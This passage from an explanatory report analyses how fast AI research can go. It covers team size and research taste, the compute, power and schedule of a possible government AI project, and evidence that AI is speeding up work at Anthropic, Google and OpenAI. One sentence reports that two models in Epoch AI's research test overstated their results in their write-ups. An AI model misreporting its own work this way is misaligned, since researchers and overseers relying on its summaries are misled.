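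SlowCorp also has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no time to change its methods. Another reader suggested that a company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated far more of its routine experiments, and would do much better than one suddenly placed in them. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from the abruptness of the change, and would happen after any sudden change, including a tenfold increase in staff.

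### Who chooses the experiments

SlowCorp also lacks outstanding researchers, which may matter more than its small staff. A participant in the same discussion quotes an interview with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who says that people in the field have long lists of ideas to try. Choosing among them is hard because the evidence is poor. A change that helps a small model can harm a large one, and researchers often can't tell until they run a large test.

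The participant, who didn't work at a leading company, guessed that developers usually test a new method with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute before adopting it. If so, a hundred such tests use at least as much compute as the final run, and a company that chooses them badly wastes a lot of it.

This ability to choose is called research taste. The AI Futures Project assumes a fourfold gap in it between top and average researchers. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, a company would need 16 times the staff to get the same fourfold gain by adding people, or 256 times with a λ of 0.5. The fourfold figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but even a twofold gap would have the same effect as multiplying the staff by 4 to 16.

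The standard production function adds up all researchers into one quantity, so it represents researchers with rare skills poorly. Tadepalli points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and allows for workers who can't do some of them at all. Adding people who can only run experiments then soon stops helping if nobody can tell them which experiments to run.

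Greenblatt and Lifland note that a few very good researchers could be very important, but many more would add little. Once the best people are choosing the most expensive experiments, another hire with equally good judgment has less to decide.

### How large a team is needed?

Outsiders know more about the growth of the leading teams than about their size. Published headcounts usually mix researchers with other employees. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that total staff at leading companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp, their imagined future company, has 4,000 researchers and engineers, of whom only about 300 have long experience in AI.

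Brooks's *Notes and References* cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project could sustain staff growth of 30% a year before its informal ways of working began to suffer. Tadepalli puts OpenAI's growth much higher, at about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of the employees at the end of any year have been there for less than twelve months, even if nobody leaves.

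Training new staff seems to take a manageable amount of experienced people's time. If one experienced person spends a month training every two newcomers, as in Brooks's example, growing 2.3-fold takes about 5% of the experienced staff's year. The harm to informal cooperation is harder to measure, but AI companies have kept making rapid progress while growing far faster than Vyssotsky's limit. Their supply of chips was also growing quickly, so their record doesn't show how much the extra people contributed.

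The same penalty suggests that a small team could still compete. If large teams waste much of their effort, a company could lose most of its staff without losing most of its output. With equal weights and a λ of 0.5, 400 people with NormalCorp's chips would need between one and a half times and just over three times as long as 4,000 people with the same chips to make the same algorithmic progress. The lower figure applies if researchers and chips are good substitutes, and the higher one if they can't replace each other at all.

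Research on ordinary software gives this some support. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one analysis in which the output of open-source projects grew faster than their teams, though this effect began to weaken once a team had more than ten members. Another analysis found higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, a "surgical team" in which assistants support one or two people who do the central work. Both analyses found correlations, however, and a project with an exceptional founder may have both a small core and high output because of that founder.

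A small team of excellent researchers could beat a large company, but only if it chose better experiments. A large company can already put its best people in charge of experiments and have everyone else carry them out, so shrinking would reduce the work of coordinating people but wouldn't help it choose better ones. A small team would have a better chance if its founders had noticed something the large companies had missed, particularly if the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is right that a new method would need little further research once found. Otherwise, it would need the computing budget of a very large company, and AI agents to do much of the work of a larger staff.

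## How fast could a government-scale project go?

A government could give one team more chips and staff than any company has, but the team would still have to wait for buildings, electricity, chip factories and training runs. Starting from empty land in December 2026, the project would need roughly two and a half years to produce its first very large model. If the government took over a leading company's data centres instead, the project could train a smaller model in about a year.

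In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

### What Apollo's budget would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how large a model a US government project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would pool the country's AI chips and spend the same share of GDP as it did on past crash programmes. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA cost 0.8% at the height of the Apollo Moon programme. In 2025, 0.8% of GDP was about $244 billion.

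Three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going to hardware, would buy chips capable of about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second. Chips reach only about 40% of their maximum speed in training, but using less precise arithmetic doubles that maximum. A 100-day training run would therefore total 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, which gave the project the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. They thought the project would reach that scale about two years ahead of the existing trend, and that pooling the chips would account for about one of those years.

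More compute alone probably wouldn't be enough to build a general agent. If the best current models used about as much compute as Grok 4, the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found implies that 400 times as much would lengthen the time horizon about fifteenfold, from one working week to about fifteen. That is well short of a working year, so the rest would have to come from better algorithms.

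Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average use. This is probably too low, because it reduces the power figure to account for 40% utilisation, and chips still draw power while waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, the project's three-year budget would pay for nearly 17 gigawatts.

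Few countries could supply 17 gigawatts. That is about half of Britain's generating capacity and over a quarter of France's, based on the national comparisons in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

### Private companies have already matched the budget

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is about three times the Apollo benchmark, but it covers spending worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) counts only spending on AI infrastructure in the United States, which was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as NASA's at its peak.

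Enough chips for such a project also exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the annual growth in computing capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it is now about 42 million. Berg and Ho's project would have had the equivalent of 27 million H100s a year from now.

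But these chips have many owners. OpenAI had the equivalent of only 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million, and Epoch AI expects the largest by January 2028 to have 3.7 million. The US government owns very few of them. The biggest of nine supercomputers that the Department of Energy announced in 2025 will have 100,000 chips, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

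A government would now speed up AI development mainly by concentrating chips. If it had taken control of half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, its project would have had nearly five times as much as OpenAI. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, that would make research roughly twice as fast.

Public money would matter more if private money ran short. Three of the four companies spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. For now, though, some of them can't spend as fast as they want. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because, as Fitzgerald reports, suppliers delivered capacity late.

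### Three crash programmes

Past programmes show how long a country can take even when it is willing to pay.

| Programme | Duration | Peak staff | Peak annual cost, share of US GDP | Known at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years, 1942–45 | About 125,000 | 0.4% | Nuclear fission, but nobody had yet produced a chain reaction |
| Apollo | 8 years, 1961–69 | About 400,000 | 0.8% (all of NASA) | The physics of spaceflight; one American had spent 15 minutes on a flight into space |
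| Human Genome Project | 12½ years, 1990–2003 | No agreed count; 20 main sequencing centres | Under 0.01% | The structure of DNA and a slow method of reading it |

The Manhattan Project is the closest match to AI development in how it spent its money. More than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. AI developers also spend far more on chips than on ideas. In a discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, one participant argues that the expensive training cluster is the equivalent of uranium enrichment, because it is the hard part and governments can monitor it.

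The Manhattan Project also used money to save time. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, didn't know which method of enriching uranium would work best, so he built three kinds of plant at once. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from reactors would make the simplest bomb design go off too early. They could switch to implosion because a small group had been working on it since 1943, and they tested it in 1945. A government AI project could likewise pay for several research approaches at once, in case the favourite fails.

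The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails because a general agent is a harder goal to specify and test. Physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and a single test would show whether it worked, whereas nobody can calculate what a general agent needs, and testing one means trying it on thousands of different jobs.

Apollo is a better guide to work that has to happen in order. Each flight tested equipment that the next one relied on. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for twenty months, despite its huge budget. A failed training run could cause a similar delay, although it wouldn't endanger lives and the team could restart it from a saved copy. Apollo also had to manufacture new hardware for every flight, whereas copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

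The Human Genome Project got most of its results near the end. Once laboratories had better machines, they raised the share of the genome they had read from about a tenth to nine-tenths in roughly fifteen months around 1999. Spending heavily on the machines of 1990 would have saved less time than it seemed likely to at the start. But the genome had a known length, and hundreds of people could read different pieces without waiting for each other, whereas research on a general agent is harder to divide up.

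### Buildings and electricity

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 had no chips running at the end of February 2025. It had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October, and Epoch AI expected 1.1 million by July 2026. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, took only 122 days, but xAI put it in an existing factory building. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing the chips and connecting them.

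Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the average American wait for a large grid connection at four years, up from 12–18 months in 2022. Developers avoid the queue by generating their own power, usually from gas, and by choosing states such as Texas that have plenty of power and fewer rules.

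Berg and Ho suggest that the U.S. government use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put national needs ahead of other orders, to claim some of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027. The full 8.8 gigawatts would cover their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts but only about half of 17 gigawatts. Large power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build.

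### Chips and memory

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that chip production grows only as fast as its slowest step. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for nearly all leading AI chips. Three other companies make the fast memory, and TSMC then packages the parts together.

The slowest step in making AI chips keeps changing. Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the main problem, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Packaging capacity is also still tight. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that, in July 2026, the equipment to expand it took at least seven to nine months to arrive.

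Government money would help more with processors than with memory. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, so a government could outbid makers of phones and laptops for more of it. But the same designers were buying nearly all the fast memory by late 2025, and some customers have offered to pay for new production lines. A government could take memory from American AI companies, but that would only move chips between AI projects, and it can't just order factories in Taiwan or South Korea to serve it first.

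New chip factories would come too late for a project's first model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes two years and a new factory takes four to five. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports a faster case, a factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 and that should start production in the first half of 2028. Its chips would still need memory, packaging and a building with power.

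Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to these waits, which would slow growth. Growth hasn't slowed yet at OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because they signed contracts years ahead, which a new project couldn't have done.

### The longest useful training run

A team short of chips could train for longer, but only up to a point. If it waits a few months to start, it can use better chips and algorithms, and it may overtake a run that started earlier.

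Suppose a team must finish by time *T*. It starts at time *S* and uses the best hardware and algorithms available then, which improve at a combined rate *g*. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* sets out the hardware version of the calculation. With algorithms included, the effective compute of the run is

effective compute ∝ (*T* − *S*) × e^(*gS*)

Starting later reduces the first factor and increases the second. Their product is largest when *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so no run should last longer than that.

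Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, and the longest useful run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6 to 14 months. If AI assistance doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the longest useful run would fall to under five months.

Leading training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer every year and should reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will then need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

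The argument is weaker if a team can change its methods partway through a training run. Epoch AI thinks developers can already add new chips during a run, and they often improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again. Still, a government can't make up for a chip shortage by training one model for three years.

### Experiments and people

A rich team can run many experiments at once. According to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expected one Microsoft site to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

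Extra chips help less when one experiment depends on another's result. Before a very large run, developers train smaller models to check that their methods still work as scale increases. Berg and Ho suggest such checks may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. Skipping these checks is risky. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

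A government would also have to move researchers out of companies and probably vet them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so a project that hired their staff without vetting them might hire spies. In late 2024 a new Top Secret clearance took about eight months. Normally only US citizens can get one, which would exclude many of the companies' researchers.

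Vetting doesn't have to stop the work, though. Robert Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months when Groves overruled security officers in July 1943 and ordered Oppenheimer's clearance.

### A minimum schedule

The table gives a simple schedule for a project that starts from empty land. The two years for construction are at the slower end of what large sites have achieved. The four months for the full run are Berg and Ho's 100 days, rounded up. The times for experiments, the trial run and the final tests are assumptions.

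| Step | Months | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Build the site and its power supply, install chips | 0–24 | Nothing |
| Run small experiments on existing chips | 0–14 | Nothing |
| Move and vet staff | 0–8 | Nothing |
| Trial run in the first finished buildings | 14–17 | Small experiments, first buildings |
| Study the trial and fix problems | 17–19 | Trial run |
| Full training run | 24–28 | Whole site, lessons from the trial |
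| Further training and testing | 28–31 | Full run |

These steps would take 58 months if done one after another. Overlapping them cuts the total to 31 months. Construction, the full run and the final tests determine the minimum time.

If the team built the site in 16 months, as long as Colossus 2 took, it would save only five months, because it would have to wait for the trial's results. If nobody could start experiments without a clearance, the eight-month wait for one would use up the five months of slack and delay the model by three months. A four-year wait for the grid would stretch the schedule to 55 months.

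The construction schedule is optimistic. Two years is realistic for a site of about one gigawatt, but this project needs between 7 and 17 gigawatts. It would have to build many sites at once and train one model across them, or accept a smaller training run. It would also compete for memory that other buyers have already ordered.

Even on this schedule, a project that began in December 2026 would finish its full run in April 2029. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10^29 operations at about the same time. Berg and Ho expected a project to gain two years, but that depended on it starting in 2025.

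Taking over existing data centres would be much faster. The government could skip construction and most of the small experiments, which the companies run anyway. That would leave twelve months for the trial, the fixes, the full run and the final tests. With Colossus 2 alone, the full run would use about 8 × 10^27 operations, sixteen times as many as Grok 4's training used. Connecting several sites would allow a larger run, if the team could make them work as one.

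Each schedule covers building one model, which might not be a general agent. If it weren't, the team would need at least seven more months for a second full run and its tests, plus the time to work out what was missing.

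## How much are AI systems already speeding up the work?

AI systems have probably made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before. Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its research. Unlike adding chips or staff, using AI means that each better model gives better help with building the next one. If that help grows fast enough, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, though nobody has shown that this is happening yet.

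### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. A METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but the team did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

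The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that the other companies accelerated less.

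Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newest unreleased models rule out the possibility that scores jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there was a single jump.

METR judged that, overall, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

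Outsiders can't check the judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic might have gained from looking fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But its public estimate was lower than METR's. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated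 a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

METR has its own conflicts of interest. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR admits that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Growth is now 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. According to Cotra, its reasons for crediting AI with most of the rest were redacted.

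A new training method can produce a jump of this size without AI's help. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI agents could do very little research at the time.

On the other hand, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, almost entirely after that earlier jump. METR says it could be wrong, for one, if Anthropic's old rate was unusually slow, but that period was unusually fast for the field as a whole, at least.

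METR reports that AI does not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the central parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up probably comes from people getting more done with AI's help.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates this multiplier, the labour uplift, in three steps.

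The first step is to convert the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in algorithmic progress. Because training compute hasn't been growing faster, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. They must now be improving three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

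The second step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

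The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A team that moves twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this, but that growth hasn't sped up, so AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Progress has been fast for several months, so Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10.

This third effect builds up quickly. Suppose a company's staff grows 2.3-fold a year and its chips 3.3-fold. By the formula above, research effort then doubles about every eight months. Suppose this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. To keep them improving twice as fast, effort has to double every four months. Staff and chips supply only half of this growth, so AI has to supply the rest. Because of the square root in the formula, the labour uplift then has to double every four months. Starting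 from 4, it passes 10 after a little over five months.

If algorithms are improving three times as fast, the uplift starts at 9 and has to double every two months. It would pass 50 in the same time. On these assumptions, Cotra's figure of 10 fits the low end of the range for algorithms but is far too small for the high end.

The squaring step also depends on how well labour can replace chips. Cotra's formula implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, the squaring step gives an uplift of 3 to 6 instead of 4 to 9. With an elasticity of 0.61, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress requires an uplift of 7, a 2.5-fold speed-up requires 30, and no amount of labour could triple the pace. If chips limit research that tightly, either the uplift at Anthropic is very large or AI has sped up the company's algorithmic progress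 by less than Cotra thinks.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that uplift by hiring more people, no matter how many.

### What staff report

Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10. These reports are weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

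AI tools have improved a lot since then, and experiments like that one have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that 30–50% of the developers in its newer experiment had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than it measured.

Surveys can err in the other direction if they ask only about speed. An engineer might use AI to finish the day's main task and nine small jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. That is ten times as many tasks, but the company may gain little from the extra nine. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately.

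Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone. According to another METR note, maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

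Anthropic had earlier published a staff survey that put the productivity gain at 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

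However, the self-reported figures are easier to reconcile with METR's estimate than they seem. The table applies Cotra's first two steps in reverse, assuming that algorithms used to account for half of all progress.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower limit, from code merged | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
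| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

All the speeds in the table would be lower after several months, as ideas got harder to find. So even if every employee really were twelve times as productive, the company's models would improve only about twice as fast. Forecasters had expected less; according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, which would require a productivity uplift of roughly 2 times.

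### Google's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the new model, Argon, scored above that trend. Google attributed the higher score to more compute and more organisational investment.

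By late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving AI much more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

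Both accounts could be true. The October report covered the first of the four models, and AI can contribute a lot to a model without changing the long-run rate of progress. A company can also release models more often by making each improvement smaller. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google updates it, because it is based partly on an index measured over time, while the November claim is an executive's remark in an interview.

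### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method that worked as well as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

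These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because Epoch AI tested models working alone and METR assessed people working with AI. The results suggest that people still supply most of the important new ideas. If so, AI can greatly speed up the rest of the work, but the company still has to wait for people to come up with those ideas.

The first two models' write-ups also overstated their results. This is another reason to be cautious about self-reported uplift, since a researcher who relies on an agent's summary may overestimate what the agent achieved.

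### A sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

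Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss that better models can still remove by roughly the same percentage. If that percentage is 20%, the first tenfold increase lowers this part of the loss from 1 to 0.8, a drop of 0.2, and the second lowers it to 0.64, a drop of 0.16. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce smaller and smaller improvements, so something else must have changed.

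The record covers one stage of training and one kind of text, and a single good method could have produced much of the drop, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. It also doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. OpenAI places the largest effect of AI in the future, saying AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

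### When acceleration sustains itself

A company can progress at twice its old pace without achieving self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as acceleration that would continue even if the company stopped adding staff and chips. This requires each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency to make further gains arrive more than 1% faster. If each 1% gain makes further gains arrive *E*% faster, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before.

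The table shows how long successive doublings would take with fixed staff and chips, if the first took six months.

| *E* | First doubling | Second | Third | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 | 7.9 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3 |

Now suppose AI tools suddenly make the company twice as fast, so the first doubling takes three months, but *E* is still 0.8. The next four doublings take 3.4, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.2 months. After 20 months, the company has gained a lot of time, but it is back to six months per doubling.

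With an *E* of 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equation predicts infinitely many in less than four years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth. No real system could keep growing this way, because chips, data or the limits of the algorithms would eventually constrain it.

METR's finding doesn't show which row Anthropic is in, because the company's chips and staff kept growing throughout the assessment. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

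Anthropic also has a safety threshold based on pace, which it meets if capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. A company could pass either threshold with an *E* well below 1.

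The shape of the trend might eventually help show how much AI systems are speeding up the work. To test whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compares several curves, including a straight line with one bend and an exponential. A single bend would mean progress had sped up once and then held steady, while an exponential would mean the rate was still rising. After only a year of faster progress, the two are hard to tell apart.

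### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To estimate whether AI has reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three effects:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

The first effect is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines people, experiments and AI agents. The second effect is how much more research gets done when AI improves by 1%. The third is how much AI improves when its algorithms become 1% more efficient.

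The product reaches 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 15% more productive. The estimate from engineers' reports is about 9% per point, which is below that threshold.

Neither number is precise. The 9% comes from self-reports, and the 15% depends on the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If the return were about 1.6 times as high, and nothing else changed, 9% would be enough. An error that large is quite possible, because their collected estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year (for small-scale training) to 10-fold. If research effort grows as in the earlier example, that range implies a return between 0.4 and 2.3.

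As another rough check, Cotra's square-root formula implies that a tenfold labour uplift raises research effort 3.2-fold. Models had been gaining about 15 index points a year, so they have gained more than 20 since agents began to run code in 2025. Spread evenly over those points, the increase in effort is at most 6% a point, well short of 15%. It would reach 15% a point if nearly all of the increase had come in the last eight points. The result therefore depends as much on the timing of the uplift as on its size, and neither Cotra's estimate nor the staff reports show how the uplift has grown from month to month.

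### Spurts and narrow gains

Even an acceleration that passes the test might be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. If training needs two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if software uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, its efficiency can at most double.

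AI is likely to help most with tasks where it can check results cheaply, such as making a finished model run faster. It will probably help less with new network designs, because researchers may need expensive tests to find out whether a design works.

Acceleration may also be limited to certain abilities. To improve its own algorithms, an AI needs to be good at programming and running experiments, but a general agent must also handle work that has no quick test of success. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress on the first kind of ability could accelerate while progress on the second does not. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive than about when a general agent will.

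In another feedback loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside AI companies. The loop could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not, but it can run only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips, buildings and power.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and AI agents. When they looked in September, they found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

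## What if an essential idea is still missing?

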